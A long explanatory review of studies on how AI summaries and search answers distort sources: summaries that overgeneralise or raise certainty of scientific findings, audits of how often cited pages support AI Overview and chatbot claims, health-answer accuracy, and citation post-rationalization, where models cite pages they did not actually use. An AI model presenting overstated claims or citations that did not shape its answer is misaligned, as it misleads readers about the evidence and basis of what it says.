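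Three language models voted on whether each summary imposed an interpretation of this kind, and the researchers adjusted the results using expert judgements of 320 summaries. Human writers imposed one in 31% of health and science summaries and about 53% of political news summaries. Larger models, such as GPT-4, often did so more frequently, and nearly all of them exceeded the human rate for political news. The study did not measure which side the summaries favoured, and the models it tested are now old.

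In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had small or older models summarize news interviews and Amazon reviews. About 22% of the summaries differed in sentiment from the original. Nearly all of these changes were to or from neutral, rather than between positive and negative. About 6% of the summaries drew noticeably more on the beginning of the text than on the middle, which could matter for a review that starts with praise and ends with complaints.

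A later version of the study, which put the share of changed summaries at 26.5%, also tested readers. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review. The university attributes the difference to the positive framing that models introduce. But the researchers had picked extreme cases, such as summaries that turned a negative review positive. In the first version of the study, the most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral, so typical summaries might well make people less keen to buy.

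### Summaries of scientific papers

Small changes in wording can turn a limited scientific result into a general rule. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for summaries that dropped a limit on who or what a finding applied to, moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation.

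In one 26-week trial, two specific doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omits the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and a reader could easily take it as medical advice.

The researchers also compared AI and expert summaries of 100 medical articles. The odds of a broad conclusion of this kind were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds compared with simply asking for a summary. Claude models were an exception, since their summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect.

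Not all of these changes are mistakes. "The drug lowers blood pressure" may be a reasonable way to report that it lowered blood pressure in a good trial, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader statements were justified. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated sweeping scientific statements higher than either laypeople or scientists did, which is one possible reason for the pattern.

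Newer models also change how certain a finding sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to rewrite sentences from scientific papers as if for *The New York Times*. A separate model compared the certainty of the two versions. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7% of cases and raised it in 31.7%. GPT-5.4 changed it in 46.1% of cases but raised it in only 15.1%, so it lowered the certainty about twice as often as it raised it. Journalists' versions of the findings differed in certainty in 23.9% of cases, though their task was not quite the same.

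Rewriting in the style of a newspaper encourages bolder language. When five smaller models worked on 500 whole abstracts, with tasks that included summarising them, they changed the certainty of only 15% to 25% of the findings, but they raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. The researchers checked this measure against human judgements less thoroughly than the one for single sentences, and even with single sentences, people often disagreed about which version sounded more certain.

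These changes could well affect opinions. In the experiment by Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, hedged responses moved beliefs less than neutral ones, so removing "may" from a finding could make it more persuasive. In news rewriting, explicit instructions to preserve meaning and certainty and add nothing unsupported reduced the share of affected sentences from 64.3% to 41.9% on average.

A summary can also reproduce exaggeration in its source. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 abstracts that described a cancer treatment favourably even though the trial had found no significant benefit on its main measure. In one abstract the treatment was "at least as effective" as the alternative, while in a neutral rewrite it was "not more effective". Cancer experts in an earlier study had rated the treatments 0.71 points more beneficial, on a scale from 0 to 10, after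 reading the favourable versions than after reading neutral ones. All 22 models that Yun and colleagues tested showed a larger difference.

The favourable slant carried over into the models' plain-language summaries. Three models rated the treatments between 2.5 and 4.3 points higher when a summary came from the favourable abstract. No patients took part, so the effect on the intended readers is unknown.

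AI systems may often have to rely on abstracts because the full article is behind a paywall. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used a language model to rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result. In the six journals outside the humanities and social sciences, the claim was stronger in the abstract than in the discussion section, where researchers usually explain the limits of their work. A faithful summary of such an abstract would therefore sound more certain than the paper's discussion.

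## How often do the cited pages support the answer?

A reader who suspects that an answer overstates a finding can open the cited page, but this only helps if the page contains the claim. Auditors who compared answers with their citations found that the cited pages supported between about half and about nine in ten of the statements. Much of the difference comes from how the auditors counted.

### Citation recall and citation precision

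*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. An answer that cited every page on the web for every statement would have high recall but very low precision.

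Suppose someone asks about the Kell Bridge, which is invented, and gets an answer of five sentences with six citations.

| Sentence in the answer | Content of the cited pages | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. | Page A: opened in 1932 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It is 410 metres long and carries 9,000 vehicles a day. | Page B: the length only. Page C: the traffic only | Yes | 2 of 2 |
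| It closed for repairs in 2019. | Page A: closed for repairs in 2019. Page D: a different bridge | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| The repairs cost twice as much as planned. | Page E: the repairs went over budget, no amount given | No | 0 of 1 |
| It is the oldest bridge on the river. | No citation | No | None given |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so citation recall is 60%. Four of the six citations count, so citation precision is 67%. Deleting the link to page D would raise precision to 80% and leave recall unchanged.

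Pages B and C each cover only half of their sentence. Liu and colleagues count partial support when no single page covers the whole sentence but the pages together do, so that systems aren't penalised for combining sources. Page E doesn't count, because its sentence remains unsupported.

A true sentence without a citation still lowers recall, because neither measure depends on accuracy. Liu and colleagues expect a citation even for obvious statements, since what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exempt only sentences such as remarks about the system itself and questions to the user.

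In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four systems: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The queries ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam, and human judges assessed the answers. On average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision). The systems whose answers seemed most helpful tended to have the least precise citations. The researchers suspected that some systems copied closely from their sources, which made the citations accurate but filled the answers with irrelevant material. These were early products, and their scores are now of historical interest.

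### How often AI Overviews appear

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) is a much larger audit and covers the answers that most people see. Every day from March 13 to April 21, 2026, the researchers' software collected trending searches in 19 topical categories from Google Trends, a public Google service that lists popular and fast-rising queries. It entered each one into Google from a fresh browser in Virginia and saved any AI Overview along with the pages cited in it.

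Of 55,393 searches, 13.7% produced an Overview. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 9.5% of the others. The rate was 84.3% for "how" and 47.9% for "who". Longer searches also produced Overviews more often, even when they weren't questions. But few trending searches are questions, so nearly two-thirds of the Overviews were for other searches, such as a name or a short phrase.

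The 13.7% applies to trending searches, not to Google searches as a whole. Sports made up more than half of the sample, and only 9.8% of sports searches produced an Overview. An everyday search, such as how to descale a kettle, may be far more likely to produce one.

The share of searches that showed an Overview varied widely by topic, from 3.5% for beauty and fashion to 46.1% for hobbies and leisure, with politics at 7.5% and law and government at 9.6%. Google has said that it limits Overviews on sensitive topics, but it doesn't publish its criteria, and Overviews appeared for 26.6% of health searches. Phrasing could also explain part of the gap, since a trending political search may simply be a politician's name. The low rate for politics is somewhat reassuring about the influence of Overviews on political opinion, but less so for people who type a full question about a policy.

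### Support for claims in AI Overviews

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used a language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, to split each Overview into single factual claims. The model then compared each claim with the text of the cited pages and gave it one of five labels. It labelled 98,020 claims from 7,491 Overviews.

| Label | Meaning | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
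| Vague | The pages support the claim only in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. (a page gave that time for 2025) | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one page gave 2023) | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (a page described a loop around it without entering orbit) | 2.7% |
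| Omitted | The retrieved text does not address the claim | Coachella tickets are on sale at AXS (the pages named other sellers) | 7.0% |

"Clear" and "vague" claims both count as supported, and together they make up 89.0% of claims. Another 4.1% conflicted with at least one cited page, and the retrieved text did not address the remaining 7.0%.

Another auditor could have judged some of these claims differently. The Oscars end time is inferred from the previous year's ceremony, and a strict reader might reject it. But one page did give 2024 for *Good Grief*, so that claim had support in the ordinary sense, even though it was also contradicted.

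The researchers also compared each claim with every page cited anywhere in the Overview, while citation recall uses only the citations attached to the sentence. If page A had mentioned that the Kell Bridge was the oldest on the river, the last sentence of the invented answer would have counted as supported in this study but not in the 2023 audit. A reader who opens only the link beside a sentence may therefore find support less than 89% of the time. The study did not measure citation precision.

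Support was above average for political searches, at 93.7%, and slightly higher for health searches. Political Overviews are also relatively rare, and even well-supported ones can be slanted in their choice of facts.

When the same search produced an Overview on two different days, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of cases and the set of links in only 0.24%. The audit can estimate how often cited pages support Overviews in general, but someone who repeats one of its searches will almost certainly read a different text.

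### Text that the auditors did not read

Some of the unsupported claims may have been supported by pages whose text the software did not collect. These pages were on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and other social platforms, and made up about 14% of the links. Of the claims labelled incorrect or omitted, 5,658 came from Overviews with at least one such link. If the uncollected pages supported all of them, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

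That assumption is too generous, because a claim that contradicts a news article still contradicts it even if a video supports the claim. If the unread pages support only the omitted claims, about 6.7% remain.

Some claims also lacked support because the cited pages had changed. Only 48.2% of claims in the climate category had support, mostly because people had searched for the weather. Google takes temperatures and rain forecasts from a live feed, and the software often fetched the cited pages hours or days later, when they showed new figures. The Overview could have been right and matched the page at the time. Searches about school closures had the same problem. The sample included only 128 climate Overviews, so they had little effect on the total.

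Oumi, an AI start-up, also audited AI Overviews, at the request of *The New York Times*. Webb (2026) reports in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that the cited sources supported only 67% of 4,876 claims in early 2026. A narrower choice of text probably explains much of the difference between the two audits.

Google's links often lead to a particular passage on a page. Oumi compared claims with those passages, while Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used the whole page, so only the whole-page test would count support found three paragraphs further down. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may have drawn on other parts of the page, or on pages that Google did not list. The 67% is therefore best understood as a measure of how often the linked passage alone supports the claim. That matters to readers in a hurry, but the figure probably underestimates support as defined here, which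 can come from anywhere on the page.

Oumi also left out every Overview with a link that didn't lead to a passage Oumi could find. This reduced the sample from more than 4,000 searches to 1,609 Overviews, which may not be typical of the rest.

### Trivia, medicine and the news

The two audits of AI Overviews also used very different questions. Oumi took its searches from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions with a single answer. OpenAI kept only questions that one of its older models had got wrong (Ortiz, 2026, *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*). The test therefore overrepresents obscure facts.

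The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the *Times* article, reports that the Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, although the museum opened in May 1986. The Overview linked to three pages: a Facebook post by Marley's daughter that gave no date, a travel blog that was inexact, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Even a correct answer would have been hard to confirm from these pages.

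Google objected that Oumi had used one AI system to grade another, that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, and that SimpleQA's questions don't resemble real searches. The complaint about wrong answers applies to Oumi's accuracy figures (85% in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026) but not to the 67%, because checking a claim against a passage doesn't require an answer key. Webb adds that on a corrected version of the test, Google's models score within about three points of their usual result.

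The objection about real searches is stronger. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that it was "somewhat valid", though he approved of testing the product through its ordinary interface and stressed the need for outside evaluations. The *Times* article also estimated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, by applying the error rate to all of its five trillion searches a year. If Overviews appeared on only 13.7% of searches, as in the trending sample, the estimate would fall to about seven million an hour. This still relies on people searching for facts as obscure as those in SimpleQA.

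One large study of chatbots found a lower rate of support for medical answers. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 questions with a system called SourceCheckup. The system writes questions like those on medical forums, splits each answer into statements and checks them against the sources given, as Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* explains. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers lacked full support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported.

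The result for GPT-4o is the relevant one for synthesised answers. In an earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), models without web access produced working links only 40% to 70% of the time because they made up many addresses. Web search fixed the links but did not ensure that the cited pages supported the claims. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, treats whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the reader's situation as separate questions. A working link shows only that the source exists.

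The most extensive audit of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from audiences, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated 2,709 responses.

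They found at least one significant problem in 45% of responses and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. The sourcing question was whether the source provided supported the claims, but a response could also fail by giving no source or by describing its sources in a way nobody could verify. Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its responses, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall sourcing figure would be about 18%.

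In one case, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and Gemini presented a joke from a satirical radio programme as evidence. It linked to a video by *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information in the response.

The prompts may have contributed to such failures. Each question began by asking the assistants to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which most people would not do. This may have led them to credit a broadcaster with material from elsewhere, or to use an unsuitable programme because it came from that broadcaster. The audit tested the Gemini chatbot, not AI Overviews, so the 72% figure can't be applied to Google's search page.

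### Claims, sentences and whole answers

The same set of answers can look well or poorly supported depending on whether the unit is a single statement or a whole answer. The table gives the share of statements with support and, where available, the share of answers in which every statement had support.

| Audit | Answers tested | Text compared | Statements supported | Answers supported in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
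| Liu and colleagues | Four AI search engines, 2023 | Pages cited for the sentence | 51.5% | Not given |
| Wu, Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o with web search, medical questions | Sources given in the answer | About 70% | Just over half |
| Webb | AI Overviews, SimpleQA questions, early 2026 | Cited passages | 67% | 39% (counting only correct answers) |
| Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery | AI Overviews, trending searches, spring 2026 | Full text of all cited pages that could be read | 89.0% | 41.9% |

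The AI Overviews on trending searches had a much larger share of supported statements than GPT-4o did on medical questions, but a smaller share of fully supported answers. An average Overview in that audit contained 13 claims, and a longer answer has more chances to include an unsupported one. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, about 22% of answers with 13 claims would be fully supported. The actual figure was almost twice that, so the unsupported claims must have been concentrated in some of the Overviews. In 2.7% of Overviews, fewer than half of the claims had support.

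The measured rate of support also depends on how finely an auditor divides the text. Oumi judged whole sentences, which is partly why it counted about three claims per Overview. If one of four facts in a sentence lacks support, this method records one failure, whereas an audit of separate facts would record three successes and one failure.

The news audit doesn't fit in the table, because the journalists rated each response as a whole and decided for themselves what was significant. A response could pass despite a trivial unsupported detail but fail over one serious misattribution. These ratings may be closer to what readers care about than a count of claims, but 22 newsrooms are unlikely to have applied exactly the same standard.

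### How reliable are the judges?

An AI model did most of the judging in every audit in the table except the one from 2023. Google's objection to this has some merit, since a model can misread a page just as the system under test can. Auditors can address this by comparing a sample of the model's judgements with people's.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery checked their model's labels most thoroughly. Two people relabelled 100 of the claims, 20 for each label, and agreed with the model on 98. In the other two, the model had overstated the support. Twenty claims per label are too few to rule out a modest error rate, but the close agreement makes it unlikely that labelling errors produced most of the 11%. The model was less reliable at splitting the text into claims. It missed about one in six of the facts in a sample of 100 Overviews, and nobody knows whether those facts had more or less support than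 the rest.

The other checks were weaker or found less agreement. Webb reports few errors in a hand check of 25 accurate Overviews. The early version of SourceCheckup agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. A judge that is wrong in 12% of cases could make a measured rate of 30% several points too high or too low, depending on which kind of mistake is more common.

Human judges can also be biased. The journalists in the news audit knew which assistant had written each response, and many were judging how it had used their own employer's work. Their expertise helped them spot distortions, but the broadcasters have an interest in the result because they want AI companies to face stricter rules and give publishers more control.

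### Have the citations improved?

Only an audit that repeats the same method can show a trend in how often cited pages support the answer. The share of supported statements rises from 51.5% in 2023 to about 70% in 2025 and 89.0% in 2026, but these figures come from audits that used different methods. Two of the audits examined AI Overviews within about two months of each other in early 2026, and their results differ by 22 points. The auditors' choices of questions and text can evidently change the figure by as much as several years of progress might.

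In the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, 51% of AI responses had a significant problem of some kind. In its share of the later audit, this fell to 37%. The drop suggests real improvement, but the figures cover accuracy and context as well as sourcing, and the method changed somewhat between the rounds. In July 2026, the European Broadcasting Union was still citing its 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those figures describe products that are now more than a year old.

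Oumi compared AI Overviews' answers to the same 158 questions before and after Google moved the feature from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. On these questions, the answers became more accurate, but their citations became less useful for checking them. The share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while the share of Overviews that were correct but also contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The *Times* article described the last two figures as percentages of the correct answers, but Webb gives them as percentages of all 158. Among correct answers alone, the rise was from about 42% to 60%. The size of the change is uncertain because the sample is small and the test counted only the linked passages.

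## Does support from a source make an answer right?

A page can support a false statement. The *New York Times* article on Oumi's audit describes an experiment in which Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, wrote a blog post naming himself the winner of an invented hot dog eating championship in South Dakota. A day later, Google listed him first among technology journalists known for competitive eating and mentioned his victory. A reader who found the blog post would have seen that it supported Google's answer.

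Hoaxes are an extreme case. More often, an answer matches its sources but leaves out something the reader needed to know. Citations can also mislead when the model cites a page it did not use, which is harder to notice.

### Checking health answers against their sources

Agnoli and colleagues measured support and accuracy in the same answers. In September 2026 they entered 3,611 health questions into Google, which returned an AI Overview for 3,481 of them. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test that pairs realistic health conversations with doctors' criteria for a good reply.

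The Overviews contained 24,060 statements, each a paragraph or bullet point. The researchers could check about half of them against the pages they cited. Another 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. The rest were headings, conversational remarks, or statements that linked to at least one page the software could not read.

HallOumi, a freely available model from Oumi, classified statements by whether the attached pages supported them. A statement passed if the pages supported at least half of its factual sentences. Of the checkable statements, 47.1% passed.

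HallOumi was too strict. Two people judged 100 of the statements and agreed with it on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, HallOumi rejected a statement that the person considered supported. It passed 51 of the 67 statements that people considered supported (76.1%) and 3 of the 33 that they considered unsupported (9.1%).

The researchers used these two rates to correct the result. If 567 of every 1,000 statements really have support, HallOumi will pass about 432 of them, along with about 39 of the other 433. That makes 471, the share it actually passed. In general, the corrected share is the observed share minus the rate of wrong passes, divided by the difference between the two rates:

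(0.471 − 0.091) / (0.761 − 0.091) = 0.567

The estimate of 56.7% has a wide range, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because it depends on only 100 human judgements. The two people judged different statements, so we can't tell how often they would have agreed. Even the top of the range is well below the 89% that an audit found for trending searches, but that audit used simpler searches and a looser test of support.

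### What doctors wanted the answers to say

Under HealthBench's criteria, an answer might gain 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, graded each Overview against the criteria. The score is the total points divided by the maximum available.

| Measure | Result |
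|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.2% of available points |
| Completeness | 21.6% of available points |
| Overviews containing an inaccurate or harmful claim that doctors had named in advance | 22.2% of 2,065 |
| Emergency questions answered with suitably urgent advice to seek care | 94.9% of 413 |

An answer loses accuracy points for leaving out information it ought to contain as well as for false statements, and missing content accounted for 89% of the points lost. An accuracy score of 54.2% therefore does not mean that almost half of the statements were false. Overviews were also at a disadvantage because they are somewhat shorter than the chatbot replies the criteria were designed for.

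The harmful claims are more worrying. Doctors had anticipated specific errors, such as recommending blood tests every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Even among Overviews that passed a general check for factual errors, 28% made a claim of this kind. But the 22.2% covers only questions for which doctors had anticipated a specific error, and these may be harder than the rest.

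GPT-4.1's grades are also less certain than they look. The model agreed with doctors slightly better than doctors agreed with one another, but that comparison used only general criteria that apply to many conversations. About 85% of the criteria in this study applied to a single conversation, and the research team did not have the clinical expertise to check those grades.

### Why didn't better-supported Overviews score higher?

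The share of an Overview's statements that had support was almost unrelated to its combined score for accuracy and completeness. The rank correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that better-supported Overviews always scored higher. Overviews with no citations averaged 40.4% on that score, and those with citations averaged 39.2%.

Support may still be useful for judging a particular statement. The researchers compared whole Overviews, and the score depends heavily on what an Overview leaves out, which doesn't affect its support. Four well-sourced sentences about treating a fever at home would have perfect support but earn few points if the doctors wanted a list of danger signs.

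Measurement errors could also hide a real relation. An Overview had about four checkable statements on average, so one wrong verdict from HallOumi could change its support rate by 25 percentage points. Random errors of this size pull a correlation towards zero. Still, readers who check how many of a health Overview's citations support its statements will apparently learn little about whether it would satisfy a doctor.

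Agnoli and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The pages may be out of date or depart from medical consensus, so following them does not help. The model may rely mostly on its training. Or it may write the answer first and then look for pages that agree. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they suggest comparing Gemini's advice with and without retrieval.

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), researchers tested older models on medical exam questions with and without retrieved passages. Adding 16 passages changed GPT-4o's accuracy from 71.1% to 70.5%, a negligible difference, and lowered that of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, from 49.4% to 45.8%.

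Retrieval seems to help more with obscure facts than with well-known ones. Google's tests found that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time, according to the *Times* article, and the company says Overviews are more accurate because they draw on search. Oumi found that 9% of Overviews were wrong. A model has probably seen standard medical advice many times in training, so search helps less with that than with the date a museum in Jamaica opened.

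The questions in the health audit were also unusually long, averaging 44 words, and some were whole conversations that the researchers joined into a single search. Among the 1,714 single questions of 44 words or fewer, HallOumi marked 49.9% of statements as supported, only slightly more than in the full set, and the scores barely changed. The correlation between support and score was 0.06, statistically significant but tiny. Many of these questions are still longer than an ordinary search, so the results may not hold for someone who types three or four words.

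### Two answers on the same page

A featured snippet copies its text from a web page, so it always has support from a source. If it disagrees with the AI Overview on the same results page, the reader needs some other way to decide which to believe. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) looked for such disagreements in answers to 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care. Human coders judged the two features inconsistent on 32.3% of the 322 results pages where both appeared.

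Direct contradictions were rare, occurring on about six pages (1.8%). In one, a user asked whether lunch meat is safe during pregnancy. The Overview said that it is generally safe and recommended heating it, while the snippet said that deli meat isn't safe. On feta cheese, the Overview gave a warning, while the snippet listed it among safe foods. Feta made from unpasteurised milk can carry *Listeria*, bacteria that can cause miscarriage. The Overview may be right about unpasteurised feta and the snippet about pasteurised feta, but someone who read only the snippet could still eat the unpasteurised kind.

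The answers gave different numbers on 18.7% of the pages, but some of those numbers hardly conflict. For example, one Overview said babies can start eating cereal at around six months and the snippet said they can eat it by seven or eight months, which could both be true.

The remaining 11.8% differed in their conditions, in how serious they made a risk sound, or in their subject. For a question about how to bring up a newborn baby, the snippet explained how to pick one up. This advice had a source and may have been sound, but it did not answer the question.

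Hu and colleagues also found that only 11% of Overviews and 7% of snippets suggested consulting a doctor or other professional. There is no agreed standard for when an answer should suggest this, and an answer about how long baby acne lasts may not need to. The researchers did not judge which answers were correct, so 32.3% is not an error rate. They collected the pages in April 2025, before Google moved Overviews to Gemini 3.

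### Did the model use the page it cites?

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the page was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They use "post-rationalization" for cases where the model answers from its training and then finds a page that seems to fit. Readers can open the page to check whether it supports the statement, but this won't show them whether the citation is faithful.

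The researchers tested Command R+, which Cohere designed for retrieval-augmented generation. The model answered questions from five Wikipedia passages, citing them as it went. The researchers then took a short phrase that had a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The phrase makes no claim on its own, so a model that chose citations by their content should have ignored it.

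When the researchers added the phrase to a random passage, the model cited that passage 12% of the time. When they added it to a passage the model had rated as relevant but not cited, the figure was 57%. Both figures count only answers in which the phrase appeared again.

Wallat and colleagues go further than their experiment allows when they summarise this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. The 57% is how often planted words attracted a citation under the conditions most likely to produce one. The experiment shows that matching words can affect what the model cites, but it doesn't measure how often the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

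In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from this answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

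The citation moved in this way for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The planted words must have caused the change, because nothing else in the input changed. But Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the new passage could count as following instructions, because the model was told to answer from the passages and the new one did contain the planted words. They did not check by hand how often this applied.

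They also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained with rewards for correct answers. None of them cited sources detectably more faithfully, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. The rewards did not depend on which passage the model cited, so a correct answer with the wrong citation earned the same reward as one with the right citation.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) measures reliance on training more directly. The researchers changed a fact in every passage that mentioned it. A model that still gave the original fact had not taken it from the passages. In four models that are small by current standards (3 to 14 billion parameters), 8% to 20% of the claims came from memory by this test. Between 89% and 100% of those claims still carried a citation, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages.

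In that experiment, anyone who opened the cited passage would have found that it contradicted the claim. Normally the model's memory and the page agree, so the reader has no such clue. Outsiders also cannot run these tests on AI Overviews, because they don't control the text that Google gives to Gemini.

### How a model decides to add a citation

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined what happens inside Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, when it adds a citation. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and gave it one document each time. The document was either relevant ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") or about something else. In the first case the model usually added a citation after its answer, and in the second it usually just ended the sentence.

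The researchers then copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. If values from the run with the relevant document make the model more likely to cite in the other run, the part of the network that produced them contributes to whether the model cites.

An early part of the network detected that "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question. Later parts passed this signal on and combined it with others, until the model was more likely to produce a citation than a full stop. The model's internal representation of the answer, Kampala, was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss could restore over 90% of missing citations by strengthening the parts involved, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Whether the model cites a source therefore seems to be partly separate from which answer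 it gives.

Matching names is crude, but it worked here because the irrelevant documents were about other subjects. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital. The researchers did not trace how the model arrived at "Kampala", so they cannot say whether the document influenced its answer.

### When does this matter to a reader?

Where the model found a claim usually makes no difference to a reader who only wants to verify it and who opens the link. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes sources that support a statement from sources that caused the model to produce it. A common test for support is whether one could truthfully put "According to this page" in front of the statement. If an answer gives a museum's opening date and links to a newspaper report from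 the following day, the reader has good evidence for the date even if it came from the model's training.

Citation faithfulness matters more to people who don't open the link. A link to a hospital's website suggests that the hospital's advice shaped the answer. If the model wrote the answer first and added the link afterwards, the hospital's reputation makes the answer look better researched than it was.

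Whether a model based its answer on the source it cites can also matter to readers who check the citation. A model that picked up the blog's false claim about vinegar and dandelions in training could cite the blog, and a reader who followed the link would find the claim there. If the model had based its answer on all four pages, it would probably have mentioned that the dandelions grow back. A faithful citation would not guarantee this, because the model could have used the blog alone.

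Wallat and colleagues argue that faithfulness is especially important in law and medicine, where documents can be too complex for a simple check of support. Knowing that the model used a page offers some reassurance to a reader who cannot judge whether the page supports a claim, but only a little, since the model may have misread it.

Knowing which passage a model used is more helpful for finding out what went wrong than a search for supporting text, which would not identify the cause. *ContextCite* (2024) presents a method for tracing a statement to the parts of the input that led the model to produce it. If the model misread a sentence, the method can identify that sentence so a person can correct the mistake.

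Some professional users need both kinds of source. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a lawyer working with a legal document written by AI, who needs supporting sources to make sure that the document complies with local law and also needs to know which documents the model borrowed from. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) examines cases in which a model cites a real and accurate legal authority, but the model's verdict does not depend on that authority. A lawyer might expect that showing the authority does not apply would change the verdict, but it might not.

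## Who chooses the sources, and on what grounds?

Readers can't tell from a citation, even a faithful one, why the system picked that page over others. Google says the pages cited in AI Overviews come from "top web results", but it doesn't document how closely they match the search results on the same screen. Auditors can study source selection, meaning which pages the system chooses to retrieve, use and cite, only by comparing the cited pages with those search results.

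### How far do citations match the search results?

Xu and colleagues' audit of trending searches found that, on average, 29.8% of the websites cited in an Overview did not appear on the first page of results. Agnoli and colleagues compared individual pages rather than whole websites for health questions, and found that the Overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five results.

These percentages measure different things. Suppose an Overview cites eight pages, two of which are among the top five results. It has cited 40% of the top five, but 75% of its citations come from elsewhere. The share of citations that were among the top five results was similar in both audits, at about 27% of the readable pages cited in the health audit and 31.5% of the domains cited for trending searches. These figures are only roughly comparable because one audit counted pages and the other counted websites.

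Citing pages from outside the top results isn't a fault in itself. Xu and colleagues found that cited websites missing from the first page were slightly more credible than those on it. Social platforms made up 3.4% of the links to websites missing from the first page, compared with 18.5% for those on it. They infer that Google uses different criteria to select sources for Overviews than to rank results. Query fan-out could also contribute, since the extra searches would return pages that the user's own search did not.

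In the health audit, 9.4% of Overviews cited no sources. The share was 17.6% for high-risk questions, where a poor answer could do more harm, and 6.4% for low-risk ones. Many of the high-risk questions were long, however. Among short single questions, the share was 7.5% for high-risk questions and 4.3% for low-risk ones.

### Are the cited sources more credible?

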